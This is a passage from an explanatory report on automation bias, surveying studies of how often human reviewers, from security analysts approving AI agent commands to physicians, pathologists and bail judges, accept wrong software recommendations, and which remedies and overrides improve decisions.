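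The experiment also had no group that knew to look for danger, so it can't distinguish testers who failed to recognise the command from those who never read it. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew the game was a test. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. People who expect an attack can usually recognise a blatant one, which suggests many of Anthropic's testers were not looking for danger.

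Wauters found that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but some did so by refusing nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

Under the cost formula, a miss rate like the testers' greatly raises how costly a dangerous command must be for review to be worthwhile. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, asking a perfect reviewer is worthwhile when a dangerous command would cost at least as much as 1,000 reviews. That threshold rises to about 7,400 reviews if the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, and to 20,000 if the reviewer catches 5%.

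### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested whether physicians with some knowledge of how language models fail still accept wrong recommendations from them. The study ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, now an old model. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

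Three physicians scored the answers without knowing each participant's group. They marked the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% when half the advice was wrong.

Those averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The adjustment uses a statistical model to allow for other things that might affect the scores, such as physicians' experience. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group a little stronger. Adjustment widened the gap, which suggests that the group with wrong advice started with a slight advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

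Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the error group and 90.5% in the other group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the error group came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians in the error group were right on only about 62% of the altered ones, a drop of nearly 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the drop among those who did consult it was about 41 points.

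No group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines any harm from misleading physicians who would have been right alone with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 72-physician trial of a prompt meant to reduce this harm.

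### Errors that reviewers lack the knowledge to see

How often reviewers accept a wrong recommendation can depend more on the kind of error than on the kind of reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had written, and judged whether the value was right. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four values were wrong and three were right.

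People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke a rule in the instructions, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. The same people, reviewing values from the same supposed AI, therefore accepted 18% of the spelling errors and 69% of the rule violations.

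Deference to the AI is only one possible reason for the 69%. In one table, the AI's value was right, but recognizing this required technical knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity, and 79% of people wrongly rejected the value. Someone who simply trusted the AI would have accepted it. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's values, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the errors people would have made alone.

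In the experiment, people with favourable attitudes to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, accepted more wrong values than sceptics did and were less accurate overall. People who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not suffer. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong.

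Participants spent about the same time on tables with wrong values (54 seconds) as on those with right ones (55 seconds), so a manager could not have told from review time alone that anything was wrong.

### Right answers overturned

In pathology, researchers have counted only the cases where incorrect software advice changed an expert's correct answer. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the estimates two weeks later with help from software. The software was a working model with no planted errors. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

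An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts switched to the software's side of that threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). By this measure, following the software did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentage on average, and the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

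The 7% rate is lower than the others, but it is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which nobody could have made this mistake because the software was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Suppose the software misclassified five of the 20 images, which gives 140 assessments, and the experts had originally been right in 100 of them. They would then have abandoned 38% of the correct answers that the software contradicted.

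But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the software. Experts whose unaided estimates are off by about 14 points will sometimes give an estimate on the other side of 25% when they look at the same image again. A third round without advice, or a group that repeated the task without it, would have shown how often this happens.

Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts abandoned right answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their estimates in those cases were off by about 28 points under time pressure, compared with about 19 otherwise.

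The method comes from a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the studies in that review found that wrong advice overturned right answers in 6–11% of consultations. Most of the studies concerned tasks other than reading images, and they predate today's language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article about infectious disease consultation, cites a higher figure from a study of the automated readings that electrocardiographs print beside a patient's heart trace. Clinicians in that study accepted a quarter of the machine's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

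### Do experts resist wrong advice better?

Experience helps, though the best-known experiment suggests that it does not help enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

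| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate the mammogram correctly, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The comparison is again between right and wrong advice, with no unaided readings. Radiologists had several categories to choose from, so some of their wrong ratings may not have matched the AI's suggestion.

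The pathology experts with more years of practice moved less towards the software's estimate. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the software and 1 means adopting its answer, the average was 0.51. This fell by about 0.06 with each of the three steps in experience from under five years to over 15. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

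Some researchers argue that the problem is much smaller outside the laboratory. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to do things such as predict whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Two more gave experts a task unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. These groups add up to ten, not nine, so one of the counts is off. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

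This is a good reason to distrust results from crowd workers, including those in the emissions experiment. It also weakens Anthropic's result, since the testers, though professionals, were not working on their own projects. But counting studies for and against doesn't account for their size. Experts are hard to recruit, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Most of the studies that found automation bias also involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check, so the type of task may explain some of what Ziadeh and Knoche attribute to motivation.

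Security professionals in the phishing trial showed strong automation bias even though their pay depended partly on accuracy. This suggests that the bias is not limited to amateurs who don't care about being right. However, the trial was artificial in that nobody would lose money or data if the analysts let an attack through.

### Why the rates do not average

It would be convenient to have a single figure for how often people accept wrong advice. The studies do not provide one, because they count different things:

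| Study | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands that testers approved, one per session | 86% |
| Wauters | Threats that the average player missed when a third of commands were threats | 34% |
| Phishing trial | Attacks missed after a wrong "harmless" verdict | 46% |
| Beck and colleagues | Wrong values accepted, by type of error | 18–69% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right answers overturned, as a share of all assessments | 7% |
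| Mammography experiment | Wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion, by experience | 55–80% |

The average of 86%, 34%, 46% and 7% is about 43%, but it does not describe any real group of reviewers. Even a single reviewer can have two very different rates, depending on the denominator. If software errs in 14% of cases and a reviewer accepts half of its wrong recommendations, the rate is 50% of wrong recommendations but 7% of all decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, reports rates below 10% in both samples for switching to wrong advice. Neither that result nor the pathologists' 7% is comparable with Anthropic's 86%.

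People also look harder for errors when they expect them. In Wauters's game a third of the commands were threats, while Anthropic's testers met one after a run of safe prompts. An organisation whose software is rarely wrong is closer to the second situation, so a rate from the game would greatly overstate its reviewers' reliability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the task, interface design and people's accountability among the factors that affect automation bias.

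Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on trust, reliance and performance at the software's own task often fail to show when the software is useful to clinicians. For instance, a physician might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a valuable test because of it. A count of accepted and rejected suggestions would miss that benefit.

An organisation deciding on staffing or thresholds needs to measure how often its own reviewers accept wrong recommendations, on its own kinds of case, with errors about as rare as they are in practice. If it planted 100 wrong recommendations over several months and reviewers accepted 46, it would know the true rate to within about ten percentage points.

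## Why do reviewers stop checking, and what makes them check?

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and when the software is usually right, most checks find no error. Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare, because time is short, or because they misjudge how reliable the software is. Some have little to lose from a mistake, and some are out of practice at doing the work themselves. Researchers have tested remedies for most of these causes. Several make people reject more wrong advice, but often more right advice too.

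### When a check is not worth the effort

Checking becomes less rewarding as software gets more accurate. Suppose checking a verdict takes two minutes and exposes 83% of wrong ones. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer spends about 24 minutes on checks for every error caught. If it is wrong 1% of the time, that rises to about four hours.

The formula for when a review is worthwhile also describes the analyst's choice, if the analyst's losses replace the company's. In the queue of 1,000 alerts, the company wants a check on every one with a risk above about 6%. But if a missed attack means a loss of 100 for the company and only 20 for the analyst, through embarrassment or a poor appraisal, checking is worthwhile for the analyst only above about 30%. The 200 alerts with a 15% risk fall between these thresholds. A purely self-interested analyst would leave them unchecked and miss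 about 25 attacks that a check would have caught.

An organisation can narrow this gap by making checks easier or attaching greater consequences to mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches in a series of online experiments. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

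In the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, highlighting the route reduced over-reliance. If the estimated effect is in log-odds, as it appears to be, it would cut a 50% over-reliance rate to about 15%. People also chose the right exit more often overall, so they had not simply become suspicious of every answer. In smaller mazes, highlighting made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help even in the largest mazes, probably because they also took a lot of work to follow. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

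Most real errors are harder to expose than a path through a wall. A language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, people who saw them made more mistakes than people who had none, whether the AI gave a bare answer, added its reasoning or highlighted text. With bare answers, the tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the online participants on 76%. An explanation helps when it points to something the reviewer can verify quickly, like the screenshots that persuaded the university's analysts to use their agent.

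### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think about a case before the advice can influence them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them with ordinary advice in a study with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design required people to answer before they saw the advice, then let them change their answer. Another showed the advice only on request, and the third made people wait 30 seconds for it.

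| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs together cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the figures imply that accuracy on questions where the advice was right fell from about 72% to 67%, probably because people rejected more good advice. The table combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a forced first answer.

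The benefit also depended on the person. Participants had to choose a replacement ingredient as well, and very few got both choices right when the advice was wrong. Among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share who got both right from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Later experiments are less encouraging. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with AI predictions that were right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, participants answered first and saw the prediction only if it disagreed with them. They followed the AI less often than when they saw its advice from the start, but they rejected correct advice as well as incorrect advice. In another, people could ask for the AI's advice, and they then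 followed it more often than people who got it automatically. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments.

When software is this accurate, a remedy that made people reject ten percentage points more of the wrong advice would not improve overall accuracy if it also made them reject just 0.8 points more of the right advice. The remedy might still be worthwhile in security, where a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

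Forcing designs can also fail outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce bias in psychiatric judgements of the risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Some participants first had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan, which, according to the abstract, "most effectively reduced overreliance". But their over-reliance differed significantly only from that of a group asked what would happen if a step changed, and was not significantly lower than that of a group asked no questions. After adjustment for personal characteristics, people who answered the assumption questions gave less accurate feedback than people who answered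 none.

Requiring reviewers to answer before they see the advice adds time to every case. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts with advice were only about 15 seconds faster per email, and having to reach a verdict alone first would cancel that saving. A company could limit the added time by requiring first answers only for the types of case where a mistake does the most damage.

### When errors are rare

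People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when searching for them is their only task. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images made to look like luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. After many images without a target, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

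Specialists show the same effect. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening practice over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists from the practice read the same 100 cases as a set, in which half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. This is a problem for anyone who reviews accurate software, because its remaining errors are less rewarding to look for and easier to overlook. The effect may also contribute to the falling catch rate over long coding sessions.

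Airports deal with this by planting test cases. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then reveals that it was fake after the screener responds. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers bring them, and they get feedback that ordinary work seldom provides. In laboratory studies from 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again, largely by making people more willing to report a target. That willingness also produces more false alarms, so planted errors in a triage queue would probably make analysts reject more correct verdicts.

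Suppose an analyst reviews 300 verdicts a day, of which three are wrong. Adding 30 planted errors would raise the share of wrong verdicts from 1% to 10% and the workload by a tenth. If the analyst's miss rate then fell from 30% to 16%, as the laboratory figures suggest, the analyst would catch about 0.4 more real errors a day, or one for every 71 planted cases. In the alert queue, a missed attack is only as bad as 20 extra reviews, so planting this many cases just to keep the analyst alert wouldn't be worthwhile. A few planted cases a week would add little work, and the team could still use them to measure how often the analyst misses errors. The team would have to remove each one afterwards so that an unnoticed test didn't lead to a real action.

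### Workload and time pressure

Researchers once attributed automation bias mainly to divided attention. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitoring an automated system noticed its failures easily when that was their only task, but often missed them while doing two other tasks.

More recent evidence shows that automation bias also occurs when people aren't busy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by David Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Even in simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice. One reason was that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

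Time limits have had mixed effects. A countdown did not make Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists abandon right answers more often, but it made their mistakes larger. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people an AI assistant they could consult on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Their accuracy was 25 points higher than that of people without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In another experiment, time pressure changed how well people did without help, but faulty AI still made them less accurate.

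These results conflict less than they seem to, because extra time helps people who want to check but are rushed, while those who don't intend to check will finish early. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people fall back on a model's output when a task demands more time and attention than they have. Thirty more seconds for each of 300 daily alerts would add up to two and a half hours a day, which is a lot to set aside if people don't use it. But unlike a warning or a forced answer, extra time gives people no particular reason to distrust good advice.

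### Misjudging the software's reliability

If people knew which recommendations were likely to be wrong, they could focus their checking on those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, tested a way to flag them. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

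Physicians given the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the same group, found that wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points. The benefit would be about half the harm if the two trials were comparable, but the true benefit could be much smaller. The newer trial also combined the benchmark figure with the traffic light, so it can't show which of them helped.

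The score also covers all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three with wrong advice, it would be about 15 points on those. The gain could also be the net result of a larger improvement on those three and some rejection of good advice on the others. A physician can take in a colour at a glance, so the light itself probably adds little time, though a red one should prompt a longer look.

The main doubt is whether traffic lights would work as well on ordinary errors. The researchers planted the mistakes, and another language model might easily detect a planted mistake. Models trained on similar data may make the same ordinary mistakes as ChatGPT and give them a green light. A physician who trusted that light would be less likely to check than one who had never seen it.

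Showing people how the software reached its recommendation can help them accept right advice without helping them reject wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the screen also showed how the system had calculated each vehicle's fuel use, travel time and risk of discovery. With this display, students accepted right advice more often, by a little over half a standard deviation, and made correct decisions faster. They did not reject wrong advice any more often, although the display contained the mistakes behind that advice.

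Half the students in the same experiment also learned whether the system was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%) in each recommendation. Knowing this did not change their overall accuracy or speed. When the system was somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and took longer to decide.

When there are two options and a person can't find out more, it makes sense to follow advice that is 60% likely to be right. A confidence label is more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft, and its low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. The pilots who saw its confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, a strategy that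 would be right 75% of the time but would also discard the low-confidence advice that was correct.

General warnings might make some people more careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases in simulated medical tasks. But information about errors can also increase trust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. The participants trusted the aid more when they were told why it might err.

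### What the reviewer stands to lose

Paying people for right answers can make them check more. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. The higher bonus reduced over-reliance, by an amount that would turn a rate of 50% into about 28% if the estimate is again in log-odds. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment may have had no clear effect because only the most accurate tenth of participants received it, so anyone who doubted they would reach the top tenth had little to gain from checking more carefully. When Shaw and Nave combined payment for each question with feedback, performance changed, but people still did worse when the AI was wrong.

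Accountability is another incentive. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors on a simulated flight task when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect of accountability depends on what is measured. Analysts judged only on how many alerts they close have a reason to close them quickly, while analysts judged only on missed attacks have a reason to escalate everything, including alerts the software has rightly marked harmless.

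Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to follow the software. Suppose the penalty for wrongly overriding it is four times the penalty for wrongly following it. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected penalty will override only when at least 80% sure that the software is wrong, so one who is 70% sure will still follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use tools for predicting reoffending because the tools reduced their personal and professional risk, even though many did not consider the tools particularly reliable. They also describe American physicians who risk being seen as overprescribers, or even losing their licence, if they depart from the recommendations of a system called NarxCare.

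To test how the quality of AI affects people's effort, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a 2022 experiment in which 181 professional recruiters were hired to assess 44 résumés with AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than recruiters with the poorer one. Those with the poorer AI spent longer on each résumé, were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended, and got better at working with it over time. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

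Dell'Acqua's result means that a company cannot estimate a team's accuracy with new software from how the same people performed with the old version, because they may put in less effort with the new one. This is not a reason to buy worse software, since the recruiters' extra effort takes time and poorer software does more harm whenever nobody checks it. A company could instead use the better AI and reward people for finding its errors.

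### Losing the skill to check

Even a motivated reviewer can catch an error only if they know enough to recognise it, and people may lose that knowledge if software does the work for them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published evidence of this from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out polyps on the screen during examinations. After the AI was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

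Before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, the same doctors found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Critics doubted that loss of skill was the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same centres had achieved without it earlier. That gap could be due to chance, but a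 change in patients or workload that affected every examination could also explain it. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill.

The study compared two periods, so it cannot settle the question. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI routinely and others to keep working without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided.

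The obvious remedy is regular practice without the software. Airlines face a similar problem, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. If analysts handled 30 of their 300 daily alerts without advice, this would probably take only about eight extra minutes a day, judging by the times in the phishing trial. Those alerts would also provide a continuous comparison group, although analysts in that trial raised more false alarms when they had no advice. It is uncertain whether such practice preserves skill. The Polish doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, so if they did lose skill, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

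Some skills may not be worth preserving. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that calculators have made people slower at mental arithmetic, which matters little because calculators are reliable. They are more worried about language models, which still make mistakes and can weaken the broad abilities, such as critical reasoning, that people need to notice those mistakes.

### Is it irrational to follow the machine?

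Following software that is usually right can be sensible, even for someone who disagrees with its verdict. Suppose the software is right about 91% of alerts and an analyst working alone is right about 80%. If there are only two possible verdicts and the errors are independent, the two will disagree on about 25% of alerts, and the software will be right in 72% of those disagreements. An analyst who always defers to the software will make mistakes on 9% of alerts instead of 20%, but will also abandon a right answer on 7.2% of alerts, which is about the rate that Rosbach and colleagues called automation bias.

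Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot verify in a reasonable time. Their criticism depends on how people treat contrary evidence. In "weak" automation bias, people never look at evidence they could easily have consulted, which may amount to negligence. In "strong" automation bias, they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Deference is not automation bias, on this account, if the workload makes checking impossible, because the fault then lies with whoever set the workload.

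Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 right answers that Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists abandoned as examples of the strong form. They argue that whether trust is justified depends on how well the system actually performs, whatever the person's self-confidence. This answers the possible objection that the pathologists were unsure of themselves and had good reason to trust the software. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but follows it because it has usually been right before.

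The loan officer example is convincing because the officer knows of a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The pathologists had only their own estimates, which were often wrong. Following the software did them slightly more harm than good, but they could not have known that in advance, so the outcome alone does not show that they were irrational to follow it.

A 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues provides stronger evidence of unreasonable trust. Participants in a game studied another player's past choices, then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when an AI advised it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. People seem to have set aside their own reading of the evidence because the advice was labelled "AI".

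Jovchevski and colleagues also object to strong automation bias because people in high-stakes jobs have a moral duty to exercise their own judgement. They propose adding friction to the software, for example by prompting users to reflect or showing them reasons a recommendation might be wrong. These prompts resemble forcing designs, so they may carry the same risk of making people reject good advice.

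An analyst who always defers to the software has the same error rate as the software, so the company gains nothing by paying for the review, while one who never defers makes more than twice as many mistakes. To improve on the software, the analyst has to recognise some of the disagreements in which it is wrong. If the analyst in the example held firm in half of the disagreements where the software was wrong and deferred in all the others, the error rate would fall from 9% to 5.4%.

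## When people override the machine, are they right?

An override improves a decision only if the person has information the software lacks or notices a mistake it has made. An analyst might know that the payroll department changed its provider that morning, which explains an odd but genuine email. In field studies of judges, managers and merchants, overrides did more harm than good on average, although some people's overrides improved on the software's decisions.

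People also override software when they accept its risk estimate but would set a different threshold for acting on it. An analyst might agree that an alert has a 4% chance of being an attack and still want to investigate it, although the company's threshold is 6%. More accurate software would not settle that disagreement, which is about how much risk to accept.

### What an override rate leaves out

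Suppose software labels 100 emails "harmless" or "malicious" and gets 20 of them wrong. Four analysts review the same emails:

| Analyst | Overrides | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| D | 30 | 18 | 12 | 14 |

Analysts A, B and C have the same override rate, but A removes six mistakes, B makes no difference and C adds six. D overrides three times as often as A and ends up with the same number of mistakes.

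If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally serious, overriding helps when more than half of the overrides are right. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, changing "harmless" to "malicious" helps when more than one in eleven such changes is right, but changing "malicious" to "harmless" helps only when more than ten in eleven are right. A team should therefore assess the two kinds of override separately.

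### The outcome nobody sees

To count right and wrong overrides, an organisation has to know what would have happened otherwise, and often it can't. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would return for the hearing or be arrested again before trial only if the judge releases that person. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a known outcome, or label.

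*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the best-known study of overrides, examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, the judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the much rarer recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. More than half of these overrides were therefore detentions, which is a severe problem because detentions leave no outcome to check.

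Angelova and colleagues tested two extreme assumptions: that none of the detained defendants would have offended or missed court if released, and that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

The researchers got a usable answer because the court assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar groups of people. If one judge released nearly everyone, the results for that judge's defendants would show how the whole group behaves when free. The method doesn't require a judge that lenient, because researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

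Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released only the people the algorithm ranked safest. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Matching the rates matters because a lenient judge and a strict one can be equally good at telling who is dangerous.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

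About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly 40% to nearly all of them.

The estimates also suggest that the judges often detained the wrong people. Out of every 1,000 defendants, they released about 830, of whom about 132 missed court or were arrested. If they had released everyone, an estimated 147 would have done so. The 170 detained people would have added only about 15 cases, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among those the judges released. This calculation is rough, and the true rate among the detained could be as high as about 20%.

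Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. This weakens one possible defence of the judges, that they were more concerned about violent crime than about missed hearings.

A stronger reservation is that these judges had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't have. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. A security analyst who can open an attachment or call the sender has a better chance of finding new evidence.

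Even so, about 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm with the same kind of report. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, so luck does not explain all of the difference. Neither override rates nor experience distinguished the better judges from the worse ones. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, which was associated with poorer performance.

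The better and worse judges used the algorithm's information in much the same way but differed in the other factors they considered. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

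The worse judges also set money bail more often. Release then depends partly on whether the defendant can pay, which may have little to do with risk.

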